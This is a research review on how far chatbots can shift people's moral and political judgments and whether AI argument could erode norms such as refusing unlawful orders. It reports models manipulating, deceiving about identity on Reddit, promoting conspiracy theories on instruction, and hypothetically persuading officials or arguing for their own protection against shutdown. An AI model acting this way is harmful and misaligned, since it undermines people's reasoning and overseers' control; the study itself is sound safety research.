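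The political experiments fit this well. Supplying facts was the most persuasive strategy in Britain, and in conversations about elections, chatbots were less than half as persuasive when they had to avoid facts. Facts can also change beliefs that are widely thought to be fixed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave evidence suited to each person. Their belief fell by about 20%. Costello and colleagues suggest that earlier corrections may have failed because the evidence was too weak or too general, rather than because believers don't respond to evidence.

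The number of facts seems to matter too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that coached debaters could match an AI once it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

Moral dilemmas fit this pattern less well. American participants changed their verdicts on the footbridge dilemma after a bare recommendation that contained no facts. Attitudes to kidney markets also moved about as far as attitudes to free trade, which is a more factual question.

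Framing can also shift political judgments when the facts stay the same. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 Americans how much the government should spend on defence, before and after at least six exchanges with one of three chatbots. All three used the same accurate budget information, but one framed it in favour of cuts, one in favour of increases and one neutrally. People's preferences moved in the direction of the framing.

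This result suggests that how a chatbot uses facts can matter, as well as which facts it has, but the evidence is not decisive. Wise and colleagues left out 178 of the 514 people they recruited, mostly because they lost connection or did not finish the conversation or survey. The chatbot that favoured cuts also talked about spending the money on schools and healthcare, which may have given some people a reason they had not considered.

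### Moral conviction

Moral conviction may explain why people who agree on the facts can still differ in how easily they change their minds. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that people treat their moral convictions much like facts. Across 21 issues, people with more conviction were more likely to see their position as objectively true (*r* = 0.50) and as valid in all times and places (*r* = 0.44). Someone who sees the wrongness of slavery this way would not change her mind on learning that most people in some country approved of it.

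Skitka and colleagues describe attitudes held with moral conviction as comparatively immune to the influence of authorities and peers. When the US Supreme Court ruled on physician-assisted suicide in 2006, people's reactions depended on their moral conviction about the issue, not on their earlier opinion of the court. Luttrell and Togans (2021) cite studies which found that the more people moralised an attitude, the less they changed it in response to argument.

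If conviction protects a judgment, people with the most conviction should change their judgments least when they discuss the same issue with the same chatbot. The figures in the table cannot test this, because none of them separates people by conviction. Guessing people's conviction from the topic is unreliable. Skitka and colleagues object to researchers who decide for themselves which issues are moral instead of asking participants.

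With that caution, the Hong Kong results on everyday wrongs fit the prediction, because participants were only moderately confident in their ratings and the ratings moved. The American footbridge result does not fit well, because people probably moralise the rule against killing as much as any other.

In a Carnegie Mellon University study of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, people who used moral language were more likely to shift their position over time, except when they wrote about caring for others or loyalty to a group. But people can use moral language without feeling much conviction, so this is weaker evidence than asking them directly about their convictions.

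Arguments can also change the conviction itself. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, ran three experiments on crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 Americans. Some participants read that the technology was harmful, unfair or a threat to liberty, others read that it was expensive and inefficient, and a control group read a neutral description. The table shows the effects compared with the control group.

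| Message | Support for the technology (*d*) | Moral conviction (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral arguments against it | −0.42 to −0.78 | +0.16 to +0.55 |
| Practical arguments against it | −0.43 to −0.67 | −0.10 to −0.20 |

Both kinds of argument turned people against the technology, but practical arguments made the issue feel less moral, though in the first experiment that drop could have been due to chance. Moral arguments made people slightly less willing to compromise in a game with real money (*d* = −0.16).

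In the third experiment, practical arguments lowered people's moral conviction but made them more certain of their view and more extreme in it, so an attitude that feels less moral is not necessarily weak. Kodapanakkal and colleagues chose new technologies on which few people had settled opinions, and they measured the effects straight after the messages. The experiments therefore do not show that practical arguments would make an old prohibition feel less moral.

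People might ignore an argument that doesn't match the concerns behind their view. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, a pair of studies on arguments against people's existing views, found that moral appeals worked better than practical ones when people had based their attitude on moral concerns, and worse when they had not. A carer who thinks hitting residents is simply wrong would probably ignore an argument about staffing costs. The same matching may help explain why facts worked better than moral reframing in Britain, if most participants saw the policies there as practical questions.

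### Ties to a group

Someone who changes her view may fall out with her friends, family or party. If this risk keeps people from changing their minds, judgments that mark a person as a member of a group should hold, however good the opposing argument is.

The small shifts on Harris and Trump fit this pattern, as does the anger of Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees when offered money to give up sacred claims. Wise and colleagues found something similar on defence spending. About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, with some moving further the other way. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of one issue, and some participants might have moved that way after a neutral conversation too.

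Canadian and Polish voters fit this pattern less well, since they moved about ten points on candidates. Familiarity with Trump alone could explain why Americans moved less, even if they were no more loyal to their candidates.

Group ties can also make people's judgments easier to change. The Lashkar-et-Taiba supporters in Barcelona became less willing to fight and die when they thought their own community was less committed. A judgment may therefore hold because people believe their group still shares it.

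People may also listen more readily to someone who shares their values. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit anyone who changes it. Successful persuaders tended to have values closer to the poster's from the start, and the two sides' stated values grew closer during the conversation. The finding is correlational, and the posters had asked for counterarguments. If shared values do cause persuasion, a chatbot has an advantage because it can express whatever values its listener holds.

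Group ties do not explain why judgments about the footbridge dilemma moved in the United States but held in Japan, since neither political party has a position on whether to push someone in front of a trolley.

### Arguments about harm and fairness

The arguments available to each side may also explain the difference. Pontus Strimling and three other researchers built a mathematical model of changes in moral opinion and compared it with over 40 years of American polling on 74 issues (Stockholm University, *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*). Positions that people could defend on grounds of harm and fairness gained support among both liberals and conservatives. Support for gay rights rose quickly because the case for it rests on fairness, while much of the case against it rests on authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moved more slowly because both sides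 have strong arguments about harm or fairness.

In *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) explain why repeated discussion moves opinions towards one side. Almost everyone accepts arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty as relevant to morality, but arguments about purity, loyalty and authority work mainly on conservatives. People therefore switch more often towards the side with more of the widely accepted arguments.

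To measure this *argument advantage*, researchers ask people which of the four widely accepted kinds of argument could support each side:

argument advantage = (kinds that support one side − kinds that support the other) / 4

Suppose a woman thinks harm is an argument for pushing the stranger, since five people will otherwise die, but that harm, violence and liberty are arguments against it. For her, refusing to push has an advantage of (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. Averages over many people are much smaller. In one American survey, they ranged from −0.24 to 0.28 across 27 issues.

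Experimental evidence supports the mechanism. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues. Arguments about care and fairness could sway both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity swayed conservatives.

Moral arguments may follow opinion rather than drive it, because people may choose arguments that suit a position they already hold. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* reports that people often use harm arguments strategically in debates about women's bodies. However, Eriksson and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives agreed almost perfectly about which positions had the advantage (*r* = 0.92), so the measure does not simply record which side people are on. An argument can also persuade a listener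 even if the speaker doesn't believe it. Polling trends have a separate weakness, since they can rise without anyone changing their mind as younger people replace older ones.

Some of the chatbot results fit this explanation. In Hong Kong, arguments for strictness, which stressed harm and the number of people affected, seem to have moved ratings further than arguments for leniency. Wolff's finding that only advice for the rule had an effect also fits, if most people see the footbridge case as the woman in the example does. But Lyu and colleagues' chatbots moved people about equally in both directions, and short advice to push very probably raised approval of pushing in the United States.

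The theory is also little help in predicting the effect of a single conversation. There is a strong fairness argument for transgender rights, yet the chatbot's effect on support for them shrank substantially within a week. Slow change in public opinion may require people to hear the same arguments repeatedly from many speakers.

### Arguing back

People may also treat a chatbot differently from a person. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote every reply and always argued against the participant's first position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

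Pilot studies suggested that participants spent less effort defending their own view against an AI because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. They thought an AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they believed it had no real opinions or had fixed ones.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied 266 people on 50 controversial topics. Some read fixed statements and others talked to a chatbot. People's opinions barely shifted, while the chatbots' answers moved much further towards the people's.

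If arguing back protects a judgment, and people see less point in arguing with a machine, then the same words should persuade more in conversation when people attribute them to an AI. The label should matter less for short advice, which gives people no chance to reply, and in most of the short-advice experiments it made no difference. But according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, the label also made no difference in a study where 955 people discussed conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs with what they thought was an AI or a human expert. The two results may be compatible, because people might see as little point in arguing with an expert as with a machine, but feel free to contradict a fellow participant about exercise.

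Tomaino's explanation, if correct, accounts for why AI might be more persuasive in general. It doesn't explain why some judgments hold unless people argue back more about some judgments than others. They may well do so when a judgment matters to them, and arguing back could then be one way moral conviction protects that judgment.

Differences between people may matter as much as differences between judgments. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people largely stayed near their initial convictions after repeated exposure to AI arguments. Those who shifted more tended to trust language models more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to enjoy thinking more. The last trait does not fit the idea that chatbots mainly persuade people who dislike thinking.

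### The conflict over killing one to save several

The results on sacrificial dilemmas are the hardest to reconcile. Short advice to accept the sacrifice had no detectable effect on judgments in Germany, or on judgments of the footbridge dilemma in Japan. But Lyu and colleagues' outcome-based chatbot clearly raised utilitarian inclination over 20 conversations.

The length of the argument does not seem to explain why some judgments moved and others held. In the British policy experiments, a short text had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, and Lyu and colleagues' participants exchanged only two or three messages with the chatbot about each dilemma.

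Each participant got the same principle 20 times from a chatbot that always argued from results or always argued from rules, so she could learn a general way to decide such cases. In Wolff's experiment, a participant might read in one case that she should save the greater number and in the next that she must not harm anyone. She could still follow either piece of advice, but she had no consistent principle to learn.

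The scoring also differed. Wolff counted choices, while Lyu and colleagues calculated *U*, which can rise even if nobody approves of more sacrifices. If a participant still rejects 60% of the sacrifices that would save more people but now rejects 95% of the pointless harms instead of 85%, her *U* rises from 0.25 to 0.35 and her *D* from 0.80 to 0.92. In Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, the outcome-based chatbot did not detectably raise *D*, so participants probably did approve of more sacrifices, and scoring cannot be the whole explanation.

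Nationality fits the pattern just as well as repetition. Americans moved towards accepting the sacrifice after short advice in Krügel and colleagues' experiments and after long conversations in Lyu and colleagues' second experiment. The participants who did not move were Japanese or at a German university. There are far too few experiments to show that Americans are easier to persuade on this question, but the pattern makes any confident claim about long conversations premature. Repetition of a single principle seems the more promising explanation, because it is based on a difference in what the researchers did.

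### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to hold the model, scale and length of each discussion constant while changing one thing at a time. They could start by asking several thousand people in at least two countries about 20 cases, including sacrificial dilemmas, organ sales, everyday wrongs and public policies. For each case, participants would rate the act and their moral conviction, estimate how many people in their own political or religious group agree with them, and say whether any fact could change their mind.

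A week later, one model would discuss half of the cases with them. Researchers would randomly decide four things for each participant:

- **Content:** new facts, arguments about harm and fairness, a bare recommendation, or a discussion that takes no side.
- **Form:** a short text or a conversation.
- **Consistency:** whether the model argues from one principle throughout or changes sides between cases.
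- **Label:** whether the participant thinks the words come from an AI or from another participant.

Two weeks later, everyone would judge all 20 cases again. Their judgments of the ten cases that nobody had discussed would show whether they had learned a principle or only remembered verdicts. Each explanation predicts a different result.

| What protects or moves a judgment | Expected result |
|---|---|
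| Facts | New facts work best, mainly on cases where people had said a fact could change their mind |
| Moral conviction | On the same case, people with more conviction move less, whatever the content |
| Ties to a group | People who think their group agrees with them move less, even if their conviction is no stronger |
| Harm and fairness | Arguments move people further towards the side with the argument advantage |
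| Arguing back | The AI label makes conversations more persuasive, and people who believe it write fewer objections |
| Repetition of one principle | Consistent arguments change sacrificial judgments, including on undiscussed cases, and mixed ones do not |

Researchers cannot randomly assign moral conviction, and people with strong convictions differ from others in many ways. Kodapanakkal and colleagues' messages could help researchers get around this problem for at least one new topic, hiring algorithms. Moral and practical arguments turned people against the algorithms to a similar degree but left them with different levels of conviction. A chatbot could then argue in favor of the algorithms to both groups. If the people who had read practical arguments gave way more easily, that would be good evidence that conviction itself makes an attitude harder to change.

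The experiment would need a large but achievable number of participants. Kodapanakkal and colleagues calculated that they needed about 500 people per group to detect an effect of 0.18. With 4,000 participants, 1,000 would see each kind of content and 2,000 would see each label. Testing whether conviction matters more for some kinds of argument than for others would take more people, though probably fewer than the 76,977 in the British project.

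## Whether AI argument could wear down protective norms

The experiments so far have mostly tested judgments whose weakening would put few people in danger. The serious worry about AI persuasion concerns rules whose failure could cost many lives, such as the rule that soldiers do not shoot unarmed civilians. It rests on five claims:

1. Some norms make catastrophe less likely because people refuse to break them even when offered reasons.
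2. Language models can shift the judgments behind those norms.
3. Conduct would follow, either in many people or in a few who hold key posts.
4. The change would be harmful, and not a moral improvement.
5. Other people and institutions would not correct it in time.

The argument works only if all five hold. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

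Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, made a broader case for concern a year before ChatGPT's release. People now pass on their ideologies imperfectly, as when children drift away from their parents' religion or converts keep only the parts they like. Persuasive AI could help people pass them on more reliably, which would favour ideologies whose followers push hardest to spread them. People would then have a reason to shield themselves and their children from other people's AI. Barnes thinks this could lead to isolated groups that cannot cooperate, or to stable authoritarian rule, and that either would hold back moral progress. She guessed that the threat was about a tenth as large as that from more standard scenarios, in which developers fail to give powerful AI systems the goals they intended.

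### Norms that people will not reconsider

A commander might order soldiers to fire on a crowd and explain that this will prevent a civil war in which thousands would die. A soldier who weighs every such argument on its merits may come to agree, while one who refuses to shoot unarmed people, whatever the explanation, is harder to persuade. The same applies to a general whose colleagues want him to seize power to save the country.

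Refusing to weigh an argument can be the better policy when most arguments of that kind are bad. Suppose a soldier receives 1,000 orders to kill civilians, and only one would save more lives than it took. If he judges the arguments for them correctly 95% of the time, he would probably accept the justified order, but he would also accept about 50 of the others. Fewer than 2% of the orders he accepted would be justified. He does better to refuse them all unless the justified order would save more lives than the other 50 would take. A persuasive adviser strengthens the case for refusing, because it makes more of the bad arguments convincing.

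History gives reasons to doubt that protective norms keep people very safe. In 1968, for example, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. Courts, elections and rival centres of power may prevent more atrocities than individuals' refusal to take part does.

But a norm can save lives without being reliable. At My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and got the villagers out. Institutions also depend on people who refuse to break rules, since a court that rules against a coup still needs officers to obey it. It is much less clear how much of this protection comes from people's refusal to consider reasons for breaking a norm, and how much from fear of punishment or revulsion. If it comes mostly from revulsion, a clever argument may do little to weaken it.

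### Whether models can shift these judgments

None of the experiments described so far had a model argue for political violence or for obeying an unlawful order. The closest evidence on torture is Lyu and colleagues' policy ratings. The rule-based chatbot had an indirect effect of −0.31 points on agreement with letting interrogators use any method on terrorists, and the outcome-based chatbot had no detectable indirect effect. These results are weak evidence about the effect of a chatbot arguing directly for torture.

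One experiment, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), did measure support for political violence. About a week after the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated, it recruited 1,042 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory about the assassination. A model that argued against the theories lowered belief in them by about 7 points out of 100. Support for political violence averaged 12.1 in that group and 12.0 among people who had discussed something unrelated. Both averages were near the bottom of the scale, so there was little room for a fall, and the model's arguments addressed beliefs about the assassination rather than views on violence.

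When researchers tested 25 short interventions on 32,059 American partisans, several reduced the support for partisan violence that people reported in surveys. But the researchers had chosen interventions to make people less hostile and more supportive of democracy, so the results do not show how easily someone could increase support for violence.

There is no evidence on how people who firmly hold one of these rules, and whose jobs could require them to apply it, respond after a model argues for breaking it. An experiment could recruit soldiers, police officers and election officials, for example, but it would be hard to justify because, if the argument worked, some participants might leave more willing to commit an atrocity.

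Even so, the American footbridge results give some reason for concern. But participants faced no consequences for approving of the push, whereas a soldier would have to carry out the killing.

A persuader may only need to change what someone believes about the facts, not the moral rule they hold. Someone who would never shoot a civilian may shoot a person he believes is a suicide bomber, and an officer who would never join a coup may join an operation that he believes will stop one. Models can strengthen false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with a model. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. When the model argued for the theory, belief usually rose by 12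 to 23 points out of 100.

Experiments may also understate what a dishonest persuader could do. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on the Reddit forum where people credit anyone who changes their mind. The accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. GPT-4o ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users, compared with about the 78th when OpenAI had contractors rate arguments it wrote for that kind of forum. Inventing evidence did not detectably help a model in the British policy experiments, but lying about who is speaking may work differently. However, the forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so they were easier to persuade than people who do not want to reconsider.

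### Whether conduct would follow

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that models can persuade people but thinks getting their attention is harder. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign or a cult has to attract an audience first. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. By that estimate AI is cheaper, but not by enough to transform what campaigns can achieve.

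Other evidence supports this. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely moved people's views on economic policy. Tadepalli notes that every political campaign and intelligence agency can already use these models, so effects as large as those in experiments should be showing up by now. Linch thinks current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and deceiving people.

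Barnes agrees that short conversations with strangers rarely change how people act. She reasons that evolution would have selected against people who were easy to manipulate, so easy methods of manipulation should be rare. But she thinks friends and partners have much more influence, limited mainly by their time. An AI companion or assistant could spend hours a day with millions of people.

In 2021, Barnes estimated the chances that two kinds of persuasive AI would become possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning. She gave 30% to a companion that would influence its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and 15% to an AI that about half of people would come to trust above other sources, even after a warning that it might be lying. She called these "very made-up numbers". Kalla's eight-week experiment is only a partial test of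 such influence, because participants used the chatbot as an ordinary assistant and had no particular bond with it.

A massacre or a coup does not require a change in public opinion, though. It may require only a few willing people in the right posts. Suppose that 1% of officers would carry out a certain unlawful order, and that persuasion raises this to 3%. The effect on a plot depends on how many officers it needs:

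| What the plot needs | Chance of success at 1% | Chance of success at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 officers | 18% | 46% |
| Five particular officers, all of them | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 41 million |

The first row is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰ and the second is *p*⁵, where *p* is the share of officers who are willing. A shift too small for most experiments to detect could more than double the chance of finding at least one accomplice. Requiring several people to agree gives much better protection, but only if they decide independently. If all five officers take advice from the same model, whatever sways one may sway the others.

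According to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a future AI of this kind could target someone in a key post and also that person's close allies, constituents and social media. No experiment has tested this kind of persuasion. Dishonest advice did get some people to lie about a die roll for £2.50, but that is weak evidence about whether an officer would join a coup.

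### Erosion or moral progress

Many people once refused to consider interracial marriage and would have called that refusal a protective norm. Argument helped weaken such norms, and arguments about fairness also contributed much to the spread of gay rights. Shielding every firmly held norm from argument would have shielded the norms against interracial marriage and gay rights too. The decline of a norm is therefore not harmful in itself.

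Models can also talk people out of beliefs that endanger others. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue against antisemitic conspiracy theories in an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed one, and belief fell substantially. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, an AI fact-checked claims of election fraud in experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed them, and this lowered their confidence in the claims compared with a control conversation. Since people who think an election was stolen may feel entitled to overturn it, weakening that belief could strengthen a protective norm. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, considers it good news that models persuade best with facts and evidence, though he also describes a darker possibility in which each side looks for convenient facts and invents those it cannot find.

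Whether a change of mind is an improvement depends partly on how it came about. Most people object to brainwashing but see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation between people who disagree. *New circumstances, new values?* asks what to think if an AI could rewrite a person's goals in such a conversation. People may approve of these conversations only because no human can use one to rewrite someone's goals.

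A discussion on the forum LessWrong produced a test for such cases. If an AI can use a certain kind of conversation to convince any person of any belief, then that kind of conversation is unlikely to track the truth. The reason follows from Bayes' rule, which says how much evidence should change the odds that a claim is true:

odds after being convinced = odds before × (chance of being convinced if the claim is true / chance of being convinced if it is false)

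If a model convinces 90% of listeners when a claim is true and 30% when it is false, the ratio is 3, so becoming convinced should move a listener from even odds to three to one that the claim is true. If it convinces 90% either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so a listener who knows this should not treat her new conviction as evidence. A less persuasive process can also mislead, for instance if it convinces people only of falsehoods that flatter them.

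The conspiracy experiments come close to applying this test because the same models argued both for and against the theories. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
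| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Models that were free to lie had no consistent advantage when they argued against the theories. No model could persuade just anyone of just any claim, since the shifts were moderate and the people were unsure to begin with. The true side also had some advantage in the largest shifts. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

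Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote the theories by roughly two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them about the same. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory instead. It could still raise belief somewhat by selecting true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

An accuracy rule would do less to restrain moral arguments. Lyu and colleagues' two chatbots moved people about equally far towards opposite principles, and neither had to make false claims, because each dilemma already supplied the facts. People's agreement with either chatbot was therefore little evidence that its principle was right. Training a model to produce moral arguments that experts find convincing would not solve the problem either, since it would reward convincing arguments whether or not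 they were right.

The experiments cast doubt on private conversations with one skilled advocate. The LessWrong test does not count against argument in general, because a jury that either of two lawyers could win over alone may be better informed after hearing both.

The problem is worse when the AI may benefit from the conclusion it argues for. In an online study, GPT-4o tried to convince 400 Americans either that harming a chimpanzee is as wrong as harming a human, or that harming a digital human would be as wrong. The researchers described digital humans as complete computer simulations of people, with the same capacity to suffer. Participants rated how bad the harm would be on a scale where 100 meant as bad as harming an ordinary human. After four rounds of conversation, the average rating for digital humans had risen from 44 to 57 (*d* = 0.59 compared with people who had discussed chimpanzees).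 The rating for chimpanzees had risen from 84 to 88, although it had less room to rise.

Participants also became more inclined to think that digital humans could suffer, so the model may have changed a factual belief more than a moral one. The researchers suspect demand effects explain some of the shift, because participants answered again right after the conversation.

If digital beings can suffer, greater concern for them could be moral progress. But an AI that argues for their moral status may be arguing for its own protection. Barnes imagines companies turning users against regulation with companion chatbots that seem afraid of being shut down. The study does not show that models pursue an interest in their own protection, because GPT-4o was arguing for the moral status of simulated people, not chatbots, and researchers had told it to. The study does show that people's views on the question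 are easy enough to change that such an interest would matter if a model had one. An AI with a stake in the question can still be right, but its listeners have more reason to look for arguments it left out.

### Whether other people would correct the change

Corrections worked well in the conspiracy experiments. After the unguarded GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief in the theory then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation.

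Participants were also reluctant to spread views a model had persuaded them to accept. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after conversing with a model. The share who would publish a post supporting a theory fell by 24 percentage points when a model argued against it. That share rose by 4 to 9 points when Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, but each of those increases could have been due to chance.

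Telling people what a chatbot has been instructed to do can also make it less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group that saw no label, and by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide that goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points.

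The plain label probably failed because it added no new information. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI. The people who saw the instructions reported arguing back more, which fits Tomaino's finding that people are easier to persuade when they argue back less. Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, the kind of disclosure that made no difference here.

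Even a general warning can help people resist AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in participants' political attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), without detectably lowering their trust in AI overall. Also telling them which side the model would take made no detectable difference. The model usually argued against people's first answers, so some of the change was probably regression to the mean, which no warning can prevent. The warning may have removed more than half of the real persuasion.

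These safeguards would be weaker against someone who wanted to erode a protective norm. The disclosure worked because the researchers revealed the chatbot's real instructions, which such a person would hide or falsify. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect people may pay less attention to disclosures as they get used to them. The corrections came immediately, from people who knew what the model had claimed. Outside an experiment, nobody else may know the conversation took place. People's reluctance to repeat a new belief in public slows its spread, but it also keeps colleagues from noticing the change and objecting.

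The people who should correct false beliefs may be relying on the same AI models. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* doubts that truth would win out in that situation, because people have often failed to give up false beliefs shared by those they trust.

Suspicion of AI also has drawbacks. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment used ChatGPT to try to correct participants' misconceptions about economic policy, so the warning that it was politically biased protected those misconceptions. If people learn to distrust every AI except the one that shares their outlook, they will be harder to mislead from outside but also harder to correct, which is close to the isolation Barnes fears.

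A model that refuses to make a harmful argument protects even people who see no warning. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 was told to promote the theories but argued against them in most conversations, and belief in them fell by 14 points. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied with the same instructions, and a persuader can choose a model that complies.

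## How to measure the risk

The worry about protective norms rests on several testable claims that researchers mostly have not tested. Two evaluations from 2026 come closest to testing them. One compares chatbots' influence with that of fair public discussion, and the other measures how often a chatbot tries to manipulate people and how often they change their minds. Neither covers a rule against serious harm, but a test of norm erosion could use methods from both.

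### Fair discussion as the standard

Measuring how far opinions move cannot show whether the influence was good or bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses *deliberative polls* as a standard for legitimate influence. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the same citizens again. People who disagree about an issue such as taxes may still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind about it.

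Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, which had no instructions to persuade them, and the rest talked to it about travel.

The benchmark compares average changes in opinion across proposals. Suppose a deliberative poll raised support for one proposal by 0.8 points and lowered support for another by 0.5. A chatbot that changes support by +0.4 and −0.2 resembles the poll, while one that changes it by +0.4 and +0.3 does not.

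By this measure the models did fairly well. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the chatbot conversations, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02 for questions on general politics and 0.01 for questions on AI chatbots). The travel group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated some much more compelling than others.

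Deliberation in the polls brought people's opinions closer together, reducing the standard deviation by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1, though the difference from the travel group could be chance (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than human opponents do, but they did not test this.

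A good match across 65 proposals can also hide a bad influence on one of them. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large mismatches individually, especially any that would benefit the company behind the model. They also warn against training models to match the polls, because a chatbot could sometimes inform people better than a poll did.

Deliberative polls are a less suitable standard for protective norms. The proposals in the polls concerned taxes, benefits, energy, voting and chatbots, on which people reasonably weigh pros and cons. If a norm against torture is protective because people refuse to weigh reasons for breaking it, a fair discussion might weaken it too. A chatbot that weakened the norm to the same degree would then count as a legitimate influence under the benchmark.

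### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, investments and health supplements in each country.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Manipulation wrongs a person by undermining her ability to reason, even if it fails. Honest persuasion can also end badly, as when someone follows advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it.

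Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group read cards that mostly favoured one option. The other two talked to chatbots with a hidden goal. One chatbot was instructed not to deceive, and the other to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The table shows what share of those who initially disagreed with the cards or the chatbot switched sides, and what share of all participants then committed money.

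| Subject and outcome | Cards | Chatbot told not to deceive | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investments: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investments: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: spent a bonus on a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

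The chatbots had the most influence on investments and the least on health. The differences in policy donations and supplement purchases could be due to chance. The cards also argued for one side, so the figures measure how much more persuasive a chatbot was than a short biased text, not the chatbot's total effect.

In the policy conversations, the chatbot told to manipulate used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other chatbot. Yet the two changed people's opinions about equally. A low rate of manipulative replies is therefore weak evidence that a model has little influence. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's views, though the chatbot may have used those tactics more on people who were already resisting.

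Manipulative tactics are difficult to count. A language model counted them, and it agreed with experts on about 95% of clear cases but with human raters on only 57% of a set of harder cases.

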